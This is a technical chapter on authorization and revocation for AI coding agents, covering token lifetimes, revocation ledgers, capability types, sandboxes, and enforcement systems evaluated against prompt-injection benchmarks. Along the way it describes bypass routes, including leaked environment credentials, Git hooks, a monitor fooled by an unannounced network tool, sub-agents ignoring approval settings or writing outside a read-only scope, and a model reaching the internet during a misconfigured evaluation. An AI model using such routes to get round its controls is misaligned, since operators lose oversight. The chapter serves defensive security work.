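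A lease is time-limited authority that the holder can renew. Suppose the patcher has a lease on `src/parser.py` and its machine freezes. The lease expires, and the harness gives the file to a second patcher. Then the first machine recovers and sends its old edit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an expired lease permits the harness to reassign the work but doesn't show that the earlier worker has stopped. The remedy is to number the leases. If the first patcher has lease 7 and the second has lease 8, the file server rejects any write with number 7 once lease 8 exists. The server must do this check because the frozen patcher can't detect that it has lost the lease.

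### Five minutes or sixty

A shorter lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the exposure as $v \cdot T$, where $v$ is how fast the agent makes calls and $T$ is the token's lifetime. The speed matters because people set most existing lifetimes with human users in mind, who make perhaps one request per second. For lifetimes of 5 and 60 minutes, the formula gives:

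| Speed | Calls in 5 minutes | Calls in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One call every 5 seconds, each chosen by a model | 60 | 720 |
| One call per second | 300 | 3,600 |
| 100 calls per second, from a script | 30,000 | 360,000 |

These figures assume that the thief gets the token as soon as it is issued. A thief who gets it at a random moment has half as long on average. For systems that check leases locally, Schrock adds clock uncertainty and enforcement delay to the time remaining on the lease. Two minutes of clock uncertainty extends a 5-minute window by 40 percent but a 60-minute window by about 3 percent, so short lifetimes also need accurate clocks.

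Short lifetimes do much less against an attacker who controls the agent's model through a malicious document, because the harness keeps renewing the token and the attacker keeps access. A lifetime limits this attack only if somebody decides at each renewal whether the agent should continue. The five-plane architecture builds long-lived authority out of such renewals and logs each one, so a reviewer can at least examine them.

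Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals, and a failed renewal can interrupt the task. An eight-hour task needs 95 renewals with 5-minute tokens and 7 with 60-minute tokens. If each renewal independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 9 percent with 5-minute tokens and 0.7 percent with 60-minute tokens. The harness can prevent most of these interruptions by starting each renewal a minute early and retrying if it fails, but a long outage can still interrupt the task.

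If a person has to approve renewals, frequent requests are worse than an occasional failure. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people and lead them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. They also point out that a token's lifetime rarely matches the task's. A token can outlast its task, or expire halfway through and force the agent to ask again without a record of why it needed access.

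One compromise is to give riskier permissions shorter leases. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the longest lease for a permission $x$ at

$$\ell_{\max}(x) = \frac{L}{w(x)},$$

where $w(x)$ is the permission's risk weight. With $L$ at 60 minutes, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20. Holding extra permissions also uses up a budget, so an agent has a reason to release them early. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws them all. The issuer enforces these limits whether or not the agent cooperates.

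*CreepScope* (2026) offers a way to measure how much authority remains after an agent has finished using it. It compares four policies:

- The agent has every permission for the whole session.
- It has every permission the task needs, from start to finish.
- It gets each permission at the first step that needs it and keeps it.
- It has each permission only during the steps that need it.

Comparing each policy with the next shows one kind of excess permission: those the task never needs, those granted too early, and those kept too long. The last policy is an ideal, because CreepScope uses the benchmark's answer key to determine what each step needs.

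### Switching a capability off

Within one program, the orchestrator can revoke a capability if it never gives the capability itself away. It instead gives the patcher a forwarding object that passes calls on, and keeps a switch that disables the object:

```rust
type Slot = Rc<RefCell<Option<Cap<Write>>>>;

pub struct Forwarder { slot: Slot }
pub struct Switch { slot: Slot }

pub fn revocable(cap: Cap<Write>) -> (Forwarder, Switch) {
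    let slot = Rc::new(RefCell::new(Some(cap)));
    (Forwarder { slot: Rc::clone(&slot) }, Switch { slot })
}

impl Forwarder {
    pub fn write(&self, path: &str, text: &str) -> io::Result<()> {
        match &*self.slot.borrow() {
            Some(cap) => write_file(cap, path, text),
            None => Err(io::Error::other("revoked")),
        }
    }
}

impl Switch {
    pub fn turn_off(&self) { *self.slot.borrow_mut() = None; }
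}
```

`Rc` and `RefCell` let the two objects share one slot that either can change. Turning the switch off empties the slot, and every later write fails. Miller, Yee and Shapiro use this pattern to answer what they call the "Irrevocability Myth", the belief that nobody can take back a capability after handing it over.

The pattern also works down a delegation tree. If the patcher wraps its forwarder in a second one for a helper agent, the patcher can cut off the helper alone, while the orchestrator's switch cuts off both. But the forwarder must never return anything that works without the forwarder. If it had an `open` method that returned an ordinary file handle, the patcher could keep writing through that handle after the orchestrator turned the switch off.

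Over a network, a forwarder becomes a server that has to be running for every call. Offline tokens avoid this dependence, but a file server that checks a token without contacting anyone won't learn that the issuer has withdrawn it. Parakhin compares four ways of handling withdrawal, with limits on how many calls an agent can still make afterwards. The last column gives the result of a simulation with 100 calls per unit of time, a network delay of 5 units and a token lifetime of 60:

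| Method | Upper limit on later calls | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The authority notifies every holder immediately | $v \times$ network delay | 500 |
| Each holder checks the token's status on use | $v \times$ (network delay + check delay) | 2,400 |
| The token expires | $v \times$ lifetime | 6,000 |
| The token needs renewing after $n$ calls | $n$ | 50, with $n = 50$ |

The simulation produced the same numbers in all ten runs, so it mostly restates the formulas. The call limit in the last row is still useful because a faster agent doesn't get more calls. But fifty calls at one every ten minutes last more than eight hours, so a token also needs an expiry time. An agent with ten such tokens can make 500 calls. And if the agent's own machine keeps the count, a thief with a copied token can start again from zero.

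Heartbeat-bound credentials, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes as earlier work, give a child agent authority only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. If the parent crashes, the child loses its authority after a short, known delay.

A parent may also want its children to continue without it. Schrock therefore gives every capability a revocation mode, either *direct* or *cascade*. After direct revocation, existing children keep what they have already received. After cascade revocation, no descendant can start another action. The mode is part of the signed data, so a holder can't change it later. Immediate cascade revocation works only if one shared ledger handles both the revocation and the descendants' actions. Otherwise a descendant can act before the revocation reaches the ledger it uses.

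### Work that outlives its token

Even revoking a token promptly may not stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside service. The user then cancels the task. The controller receives a confirmation, revokes the token and sees that the agent's process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the job, so a remote worker, which may never check the revoked token, picks it up and completes the reservation.

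Confirmation of a cancellation offers little assurance, because both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang propose a two-part shutdown. A central record first stops anyone from creating new authority under the cancelled grant. Then each service that can produce a lasting effect installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects further actions under that grant. The system reports success only when it has accounted for every job and message. If it is unknown whether a service still has work pending, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits.

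In the tests, the late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only updated the central record. It was blocked in two runs with fences, one with a restart and one with an outdated process. These are small demonstrations that each mechanism behaves as designed. Fences are hard to use in practice because they require cooperation from outside services, which an agent's developer often can't demand.

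### Agents with several sources of authority

Cascading revocation assumes that each agent has one parent. Suppose two orchestrators, A and B, share a reviewer agent, and the reviewer starts a helper. When A withdraws its delegation, a simple cascade stops the reviewer and the helper, even though B still authorizes their work.

VERA, which Zhou and Zhang list in their survey among mechanisms for tracking and withdrawing grants, lets an agent keep its authority as long as one valid path of delegations leads to it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as a graph $G$. Let $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ be the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point by following delegations. If an operator withdraws the delegations in a set $R$, the agents that lose authority are

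$$T(R) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus R).$$

An agent loses authority if it had a path before a withdrawal and has none afterwards. If only A withdraws, the reviewer still has a path through B, so nobody loses authority. If A and B withdraw together, both the reviewer and its helper lose it. A system that calculated each withdrawal separately from the original graph would miss this, because neither withdrawal alone cuts the reviewer off. In randomly generated graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separately calculated results missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of batches.

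They also tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 cases, an operator withdrew one delegation from an agent that had another. VERA kept the agent running in all 320 cases, while a simple cascade stopped it every time. In all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected agents in another organization, a cascade confined to one organization left at least some of those agents active. VERA scored perfectly because the test used its own rule as the correct answer, and the repeated runs add little independent evidence. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with several parents, although the workflows were controlled examples and may not represent typical systems.

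A relying service can check the result from signed records without asking a central server. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the check took just under half a second, nearly all of it spent verifying signatures. But the service can act only on withdrawals it has received, and Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of withdrawals to other systems. The rule also suits only delegations that are alternatives to each other. It would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from both A and B. It would also be wrong for an agent that an attacker has compromised, because the operator should then revoke everything the agent holds.

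Zhu and Wang point out that if a shared agent keeps running after A's task is cancelled, it could use B's grant to finish the task under B's name. They require the system to record an explicit switch to B's grant, and to allow the switch only if that grant is sufficient without A's.

### One approval, two payments

Suppose a user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The system issues a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent can't determine whether the payment succeeded, so it requests the transfer again. The first token is spent and the request looks new, so the system issues a second token. The bank then pays another 500 dollars, so one approval has led to two transfers even though each token was used only once.

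Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this *semantic replay*. Their system, CapLease, limits how often an agent can use the approval itself. A durable ledger keeps one record for each pair of an action and a confirmation from the user. The action includes the user, the operation, all its arguments and the target. For a single payment, the record goes through three steps:

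1. **Issue.** The ledger creates the record, or returns the existing one if the agent asks again for the same action under the same confirmation.
2. **Prepare.** Before the agent contacts the bank, the ledger marks the record as prepared and assigns it a fixed key. If several workers try this at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Commit.** The bank returns a receipt containing the key, and the ledger marks the record as complete.

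If the bank's reply gets lost, the record stays at "prepared" and CapLease retries with the same key. A bank that recognizes the key returns the earlier result without paying again. A service with this property is *idempotent*. A user who wants a second transfer has to confirm again, which creates a new record.

Revocation uses the same ledger. If the user withdraws the approval before the prepare step, the payment can't start. After that step it's too late, and CapLease continues with the existing key. For an approval with a budget of $b$ uses, the guarantee is

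$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b,$$

where the counts refer to completed effects, actions allowed to start, and uses issued. The ledger enforces the two inequalities on the right. The one on the left needs an idempotent service, because without one a crash after the payment but before the receipt can lead to a second payment.

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat requests by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8 percent). The rate was 58 percent after a lost reply, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result, and 24 percent after a delegation or restart. Every run contained an uncertain outcome, so these rates don't estimate how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use. Retrying is also a sensible response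 to a timeout, so it would be unwise to rely on training models not to do it.

CapLease issued no fresh tokens for repeated requests, while a system that tracked only token identifiers issued one every time. CapLease also produced no duplicates in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted processes at different points. Its ledger step took less than a millisecond on average. An alternative that kept everything on the server and sent the agent only a reference did just as well, so the protection comes from the durable record and doesn't depend on the token's format.

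CapLease still has to recognize when two requests mean the same thing. An agent might write an amount as "500" the first time and "500.00" the second. In a separate test, rules specific to each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that passed as new ones from 13.9 percent to 0.9 percent. The tool descriptions must also be correct. When the researchers falsely labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97 percent of the test cases led to unsafe actions, because the check that runs before CapLease let them through.

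### A signed limit with a shared ledger

CapLease is designed for actions that a user confirms in advance. Schrock's bounded capability receipts suit a different situation, such as an agent that may buy office supplies for up to 2,500 dollars without asking about each order. The receipt is a signed record of the agent's limits, including the permitted actions, the budget, the expiry time and any parent capability. A shared ledger keeps track of what remains:

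$$\text{remaining} = \text{total} - \text{consumed} - \text{reserved}.$$

Without the ledger, the agent could spend the full amount at every shop that checked only the signature. Schrock calls a receipt without a ledger "replayable budget metadata".

For a 400-dollar order, the ledger reserves the money, leaving 2,100 dollars available. Just before the order goes to the shop, the ledger checks again that nobody has revoked the capability and that the time limit for starting hasn't passed. If the check passes, the ledger moves the 400 dollars from "reserved" to "consumed". If it fails, the agent can get the money back, because the order was never sent. If the connection drops after the order is sent, the 400 dollars stay consumed, and learning later what happened changes only the recorded outcome. The budget may therefore run out early, but the agent can't spend the same money twice when an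 order's outcome is uncertain.

Delegation moves money out of the parent's balance, as splitting the affine `Budget` does, but this balance survives a crash and covers several machines, provided they all use the same ledger. A company with two separate ledgers can guarantee a limit only for each one, so an agent could spend the full amount through each.

CapLease closes a gap in Schrock's draft, which identifies each attempt by an operation number that the caller chooses. If the agent repeats an uncertain order under a new number, the ledger treats it as another order and allows it as long as money remains. Schrock forbids callers from doing this and says that systems must add their own check if each action has to happen only once. That check seems essential for models that repeat uncertain requests as often as those in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two designs fit together well, with the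 receipt limiting the total and a CapLease-style record preventing duplicates. Schrock's draft is experimental, reports no measurements and expires in March 2027.

### Renewing authority for an agent that has changed

Between renewals, an agent may store new memories, install tools or switch to another model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user authorizes to diagnose a failing test. The agent saves some untrusted tool output as a permanent rule and replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. If the harness simply extends the old grant, the changed agent receives authority that the user gave to the original one.

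Zhang and Zhang attach two separate limits to each grant. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent asks for nothing new. The *ceiling* $B$ is the set of effects that the grant can ever permit. If the system proposes to give the agent the authority $P^{\text{prop}}_t$ at time $t$, the agent receives

$$P_t = P^{\text{prop}}_t \cap B.$$

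The system can reduce the agent's authority at any time and can increase it up to the ceiling if the agent meets stated conditions, such as a record of successful tests. Only the user can raise the ceiling.

Evidence of good performance is a weak basis for security because the agent often produces that evidence itself. An agent under an attacker's control can pass tests until it has earned all the authority below the ceiling $B$. Zhang and Zhang conclude that the guarantee is then only that the agent's authority stays within $B$, however little it currently has. A tighter guarantee requires evidence that the agent can't create, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

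They list six kinds of change that should prompt a new look at a grant:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's control state | A new model, instruction or stored memory |
| Its capabilities | A new tool, or wider file access |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent |
| The phase of the task | Moving from testing code to deploying it |
| The trust placed in information | Text from a web page becomes a permanent rule |
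| Enforcement | Somebody weakens the sandbox or turns off approvals |

A change of phase is the easiest change to miss. When an agent moves from testing to deployment, its model, memory and tools may stay exactly the same, but its next action can be much harder to undo. A check that compares only the agent's software before and after the move would find no difference. A check on every byte would be too sensitive, suspending the grant whenever the agent saved a harmless note.

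If an operator copies an agent together with its unspent budget, both agents may try to spend the same money. Restoring an agent from a backup can also bring back an approval it has already used. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* addresses these problems by giving each generation of an agent its own identity, allocating authority to the whole population and guarding against reuse after a restore. As with CapLease, the record of what the agents have spent must be kept outside them so that restoring an agent doesn't reset the record.

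Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't extend its effects beyond the ceilings that users granted. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every relevant action and never underestimates what the agent can do. In their example of how the guarantee fails without that assumption, a harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its usual tests, but with the output directed to an outside server. The monitor classifies this as a permitted local test and allows it.

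This assumption may be hard to meet, since a company that hosts a model can change it without telling its customers. Zhang and Zhang haven't yet measured how often such changes happen or how often their rules would interrupt useful work, so it's unclear how broad a transition envelope would have to be for everyday use.

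## What type checking does not enforce

Types restrict only programs that are type-checked. An agent's actual authority depends on the account its process runs under, the credentials that process can read, and the requests that remote services accept. Together, these can permit far more than the types allow.

Suppose that a code-hosting service stores the project in the repair task, and that the patcher publishes each repaired file there. The harness contains this function:

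```rust
pub fn publish_file(cap: &Cap<Write>, path: &str, text: &str) -> io::Result<()> {
    cap.check(path)?;                       // refuses paths outside src
    let token = env::var("REPO_TOKEN").map_err(io::Error::other)?;
    upload(path, text, &token)              // the service receives only the token
}
```

Code without a `Cap<Write>` can't call `publish_file`, and the run-time check rejects any path outside `src`. But the service receives `REPO_TOKEN` rather than `cap`. The developer created this credential long ago, and it permits writing to every repository in the company. Any other code in the process can read `REPO_TOKEN` from the environment and send its own request, which the service will accept.

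Let $E_{\text{typed}}$ be the effects that an agent can cause through the typed functions, and $E_{\text{other}}$ the effects that it can cause by any other route. Its authority is

$$E_{\text{typed}} \cup E_{\text{other}},$$

and the type checker limits only $E_{\text{typed}}$. Odersky and colleagues call the missing condition *capability completeness*: capabilities must regulate every effect that matters for safety, except those that the runtime contains in some other way. In the example, the general credential breaks this condition even though the program contains no type error.

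### Casts, foreign code and the compiler

Most typed languages let programmers override the checker. An unchecked cast can turn a `Cap<Read>` into a `Cap<Write>`, since the two contain the same data. Reflection can give a program access to private fields and constructors. Programs also call foreign code, such as libraries written in C, which the checker can't analyze. The compiler relies on the signature the programmer writes for each foreign function, but the function can read or overwrite anything in the process's memory, including the balance of a budget.

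The usual remedy is to ban these features, as TACIT's safe mode does for the agent's snippets. Khan bans Rust's `unsafe` blocks, which permit such casts and foreign calls, from the budget library and limits the guarantee to code that obeys this rule. Rust applies the ban to one package at a time, so a harness's other packages may still contain `unsafe` code. Someone also has to decide which code may create a budget. Khan's build script checks this against a list the operator maintains, and a careless entry would let more code create budgets.

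Correct source code does not guarantee that the compiled binary behaves correctly. Khan makes no claim about the binary, because a compiler bug or an error in the software that schedules concurrent tasks could in principle break the spending cap. No such failure occurred in the experiments. This is probably one of the smaller risks for an agent harness, since a process that holds a general credential can exceed its typed limits without a compiler bug.

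The types described so far, including their capture sets, also don't record running time. A pure function in Scala can't send a secret anywhere, but it may take longer for some secrets than for others. Anyone who can measure how long it runs, or notice that it never finishes, then learns something about the secret. A harness can reduce this leak by returning results at fixed intervals and by limiting how often an agent may run code on the same secret, but both slow down legitimate work.

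### When an affine value reaches ordinary code

If a Rust harness loads plug-ins written in Python, the Rust compiler can't guarantee that a plug-in uses an `Approval` at most once, because Python lets a program copy any reference.

Tov and Pucella (2010), in *Stateful Contracts for Affine Types*, address this problem with contracts, which are run-time checks on values that cross between affine and ordinary code. *Semantic Soundness for Language Interoperability* (2022) describes a well-known form of the check. The affine value goes inside a function that takes no arguments and keeps a flag. In Python it might look like this:

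```python
def one_use(deploy, approval):
    used = False
    def run():
        nonlocal used
        if used:
            raise PermissionError("approval already used")
        used = True
        return deploy(approval)
    return run
```

The plug-in receives `run` instead of the approval. The first call sets the flag and deploys, and the second raises an error. Copying `run` does not let the plug-in deploy again, because all the copies share one flag.

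The wrapper preserves the rule of at most one use, but its check is weaker than the compiler's. The error appears only when the program makes the second call, perhaps halfway through a release, whereas the compiler would have rejected the program before it ran. The wrapper can also contain bugs. In the version above, two threads could both test the flag before either sets it, so it needs a lock. The same race let Khan's unguarded sub-agents overspend. Python also lets code inspect the variables enclosed in a function, so a hostile plug-in could extract the approval. The wrapper therefore guards against accidental reuse, but a plug-in that may be hostile has to run in a separate process.

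A harness doesn't need a flag for every affine value. The affine language in *Semantic Soundness for Language Interoperability* has two kinds of function type, one for functions that may cross into ordinary code and one for functions that never do. Only values bound by the first kind carry a flag, and the type checker ensures that the rest are used at most once. A harness can likewise keep most of its budgets and approvals inside typed code and attach flags only to the few that a plug-in needs.

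### Tool calls and the programs they start

Typed wrappers constrain the developer but not the model, whose tool calls are only text. The dispatcher, the part of the harness that turns this text into a function call, has to hold every agent's capabilities and select one for each request. If it selects the patcher's write capability for a call from the runner, the program still type-checks.

Similar mistakes happen when one agent starts another. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about Goose, an open-source coding agent. The user had set the parent session to require approval for sensitive tools, but the sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran such tools without asking. In a report about OpenAI's Codex, a sub-agent assigned a read-only review of code changes generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository. The repository was unchanged, so inspecting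 it afterwards would not have revealed the write. These are single reports from users, but each shows one part of the system failing to apply a limit that existed in another.

Type checking does not cover other programs that the harness starts. The operating system runs the new process under the same account and normally gives it a copy of the environment variables. In the repair task, `pytest` therefore receives `REPO_TOKEN`. The patcher's code, which runs inside `pytest`, could use the token to publish to any of the company's repositories without calling `publish_file`.

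Git, the version-control program, has the same problem in a less obvious form. Zhang (2026) points out in *Agent libOS* that Git can start other programs, which a developer might not realize when permitting an agent to run `git` to record changes. Git runs hooks, which are scripts attached to events such as a commit. It also passes files through filters and uses helper programs for passwords and network connections. A model that can supply arbitrary arguments can therefore choose indirectly which code runs or where data goes, even if a wrapper blocks the obvious options.

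Agent libOS, a runtime for agents that keep changing their own tools and memory, replaces the `git` command with a fixed set of typed operations on a single repository. An agent can inspect files, commit changes, manage branches and use remote repositories that are already configured, but it can't pass extra arguments, change the configuration or supply a new address. The runtime turns off hooks and external editors, and does not start an operation if the repository's configuration selects an outside filter or helper.

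Before each change, the agent must present a token it received when it last read the repository. The token is a fingerprint of the repository's state, including the current commit and configuration. The runtime locks the repository and compares the fingerprint again just before it acts, and it refuses the agent's change if the state has changed since that read. The token gives the agent no permission by itself.

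These precautions cover only Git operations that go through the runtime. Zhang acknowledges that if an agent may also run an interpreter or another native program, that program can start the ordinary `git` with the user's full authority. An agent that is allowed to run `pytest` can therefore bypass the precautions.

### Closing the other routes

The developer can shrink $E_{\text{other}}$ by moving the credential to a gateway, a separate program that receives the agent's request, checks it, adds the credential and forwards it to the service. If only the gateway has `REPO_TOKEN`, neither the harness nor `pytest` can use it directly. The gateway has to run under a different account or on a different machine, because other programs under the developer's account could probably read its files or memory if it ran there too. The developer also has to remove any other credential the service would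 accept, such as a password saved in the home directory.

A gateway doesn't protect local files. To protect them, the harness can run each command in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a process can use. The limits apply to every program that the process starts, so they cover `pytest` and the code it loads, which type checking does not. A sandbox can allow or block access to the code-hosting service, but it generally can't distinguish a harmless upload from a damaging one. The runner and the patcher each need their own sandbox, because sharing one would give them the same access.

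The protection depends on the settings actually in force. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Tan and colleagues describe one case in which Claude Mythos 5 had been told it was in an offline simulation while the public internet was reachable.

The strongest place for a check is the resource itself. If the code-hosting service accepts only a signed token for particular files, the check applies to every program that sends a request, including one that got around the harness. A copied token may still work unless the service also requires proof of possession. The main obstacle is that the service's operator has to support such tokens, and most developers can't change the services they use. A reasonable substitute is a credential that the service can already restrict, for example to one repository, with a gateway to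 enforce the finer limits.

In the repair task, these measures overlap little. The sandbox for `pytest` has no network access and can write only to a temporary directory. The patcher's tool calls go through the harness, which checks their paths. Publishing goes through a gateway whose credential works only for this repository. Malicious code in `src` can still spoil the test results, but it can't delete the developer's home directory or publish anything by itself. The types still help the developer avoid mistakes in the harness, but the outer limit on what the code can do no longer depends on them.

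### AgentCap: a check in front of the tool server

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put the enforcement point between the agent and its tools. A wrapper around the Model Context Protocol intercepts each tool call, and the agent must declare an intent with it, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine then checks seven conditions:

- The agent is not suspended.
- The policy lists the requested tool.
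- Protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent has already obtained the capabilities that this one requires, such as reading the balance before sending money.
- The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.

If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token for that action. In Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool server.

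The declared intent is weak evidence, because a manipulated model can declare whatever the policy accepts. Checking the arguments provides stronger protection. For a bank transfer, the policy can require that the recipient appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient's account number appears only in a document the agent has read, the engine refuses the transfer. Unlike a plain capability, this check guards against an attacker who influences how the agent uses a permission it rightly has.

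The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refused request, and each executed call that the surrounding software marks as anomalous, multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. By default, the agent loses its write capabilities after the second and all its capabilities after the third. A normal outcome raises the score by only one percent of its distance from 1, so recovery is slow. These settings could suspend ordinary agents, since three refusals are enough and agents in the CapScope experiment often repeated a request that the harness had refused.

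Delegation in AgentCap is also less flexible than in CapScope. A sub-agent's token must name the same action and resource as its parent's, and only the lifetime, the number of calls and the remaining depth can shrink. This prevents a sub-agent from widening its authority, but an agent with write access to a folder can't pass on access to just one file in it.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, with two models:

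| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Fall in completion without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 74.1% and 62.2% | 11.7 points |
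| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 73.0% and 65.4% | 5.9 points |

The reductions are large, and each check takes a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds. But each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies, using the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze them before the test. A company that deploys an agent won't have a complete list of the agent's future tasks, so its policies will probably fit less well.

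The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o fall into three groups. Some only tried to make the model write a certain answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument the policy did not protect, and the rest used a field of untrusted text that nobody had labelled as such. Suresh and Gao call the last two groups gaps in the policy. The enforcement worked as designed, but users can still lose money through these gaps.

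To help find such errors, AgentCap analyzes the policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyzer checked all 28 pairs and found none that combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also found that no agent could obtain the capability to delete a customer, because the policy required a combination that another rule prohibited. However, the analyzer doesn't yet detect the kinds of gap that allowed the remaining attacks.

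### Agent libOS: a check where the runtime touches the resource

Agent libOS places the enforcement point deeper, in the *primitive*, the function that finally opens the file or sends the request. Every route through the runtime ends at the same primitives, including tools that the agent has written for itself, so a new tool can't bypass the check. The primitive permits an operation only if

$$\text{live} \wedge \text{capability} \wedge \text{ceiling} \wedge \text{approval} \wedge \text{budget} \wedge \text{primitive}$$

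is true. The agent's process must be active, it must hold a matching capability, and the action must fall within any ceiling for the task. A fixed policy or a person must approve it, enough budget must remain, and a suitable typed primitive must exist. No condition can replace another. In particular, a person who clicks "approve" can't supply a capability that the agent lacks. The runtime checks again immediately before acting, in case something has changed since the approval.

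The operator also sets the remote addresses and credentials, so an agent can select a registered service by name but can't supply its own address or credentials. When data leaves the system, a separate check compares its sensitivity with what the operator's register permits for that destination. Zhang therefore closes the route that `REPO_TOKEN` left open, at least for actions inside the runtime.

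The main test consists of 33 scripted tasks, with no model choosing the actions. Zhang compared the full runtime with three simpler arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks that stayed within their limits | Executed actions that were unauthorized | Permitted actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly through a wrapper | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
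| Fixed list of permitted tool categories | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |

The first column of results is the fairest comparison, since the other columns divide by different numbers of actions. Asking for confirmation in the wrapper prevented none of the 20 unauthorized actions. But Zhang built the simpler arrangements by leaving parts out, so they don't represent the best wrapper a developer could write. Removing individual parts of the full runtime had small effects. Two unauthorized actions went through without separate memory areas for different processes, and one went through without narrowing when one process starts another. None went through without the approval step at the primitive, so these tasks don't show that this step prevents any.

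In a further 12 runs, a real model carried out maintenance, browsing, research and data-analysis tasks. All 12 stayed within their limits and completed the work. The runs used one model and a few synthetic tasks, so they are better evidence that the runtime can support useful work than that it is secure.

Agent libOS runs inside an ordinary Python process and, as Zhang states, is not a kernel sandbox. Tool servers it starts on the same machine and any shell commands it permits run as native programs with the user's authority. Zhang recommends running these in containers or virtual machines.

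### ETAS: a compiler check, a monitor and a host check

ETAS is a programming language for agent systems. Its compiler checks which kinds of operations each agent may request and in what order. Run-time checks cover only what the compiler can't prove.

Suppose that a program must request approval before it writes. Let $g$ stand for an approval request, $w$ for a write and $\varepsilon$ for doing neither. The permitted sequences are

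$$P = \varepsilon \mid g\,(g \mid w)^*,$$

where the bar means "or" and the star means any number of repetitions. The compiler calculates the set $A$ of sequences that the program could produce. If the program requests approval and then writes only when the answer is yes, then $A = g\,(\varepsilon \mid w)$. Every sequence in $A$, and every beginning of one, is in $P$, so the compiler accepts the program. If every sequence in $A$ breaks the rule, it rejects the program. If some do and others don't, perhaps because two branches use different orders, the compiler adds a monitor that checks each request at run time and stops the program at the first violation.

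The rule requires an approval request before any write, but it doesn't require the answer to be yes. The program tests the answer with an ordinary `if`. The host, the software that carries out the operation, checks the actual arguments each time to determine whether the person approved this particular patch and whether the patch may change this particular file. The rule also accepts the sequence $gwww$, so one approval request can precede any number of writes unless the host limits them.

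ETAS lets a developer replace real writes with simulated ones when testing, but the compiler still counts each simulated write as a request. So if someone adds a write to a reviewer that should only read, the compiler reports it even when the write is simulated. In most languages with comparable checks, handling the write locally, as a simulation does, would remove it from the function's type and hide the problem until the code reached production.

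Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent in ETAS and tested its file reading and search in ten scenarios with scripted model replies. Four finished normally and six stopped at the expected point. In a separate test on small programs, the compiler accepted both correct ones and rejected all four with deliberate errors, such as a write before the approval request. These tests show that the checks work on simple cases, but they included no live attacks and produced no rate of prevented harm to compare with AgentCap's.

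Tan and colleagues also prove that a program's requests and completed actions stay within its declared limits. The proof assumes that every action goes through the host's checks and that the host's operations have no unreported effects. A `pytest` process with a general credential violates both assumptions. AgentCap and Agent libOS depend on a similar condition, and the results for all three systems apply only where the agent cannot bypass the enforcement point.

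### Which guarantee comes from where

For an agent like the one in the repair task, the main properties have these sources:

| Property | What enforces it | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typed code uses an approval at most once | The compiler's ownership check | The compiler, any `unsafe` or foreign code, and the signatures of functions that act on approvals |
| Ordinary code uses an approval at most once | A wrapper with a flag | The wrapper, its lock, and a barrier that keeps the code from reaching inside |
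| An approval stays used after a restart | A durable ledger | The ledger, and a service that recognizes repeated requests |
| Code without a write capability can't call the write function | The compiler and a private constructor | The module that creates capabilities |
| A model's snippet can't keep a capability after its block ends | Capture checking in safe mode | The compiler, the runtime and any exempted library code |
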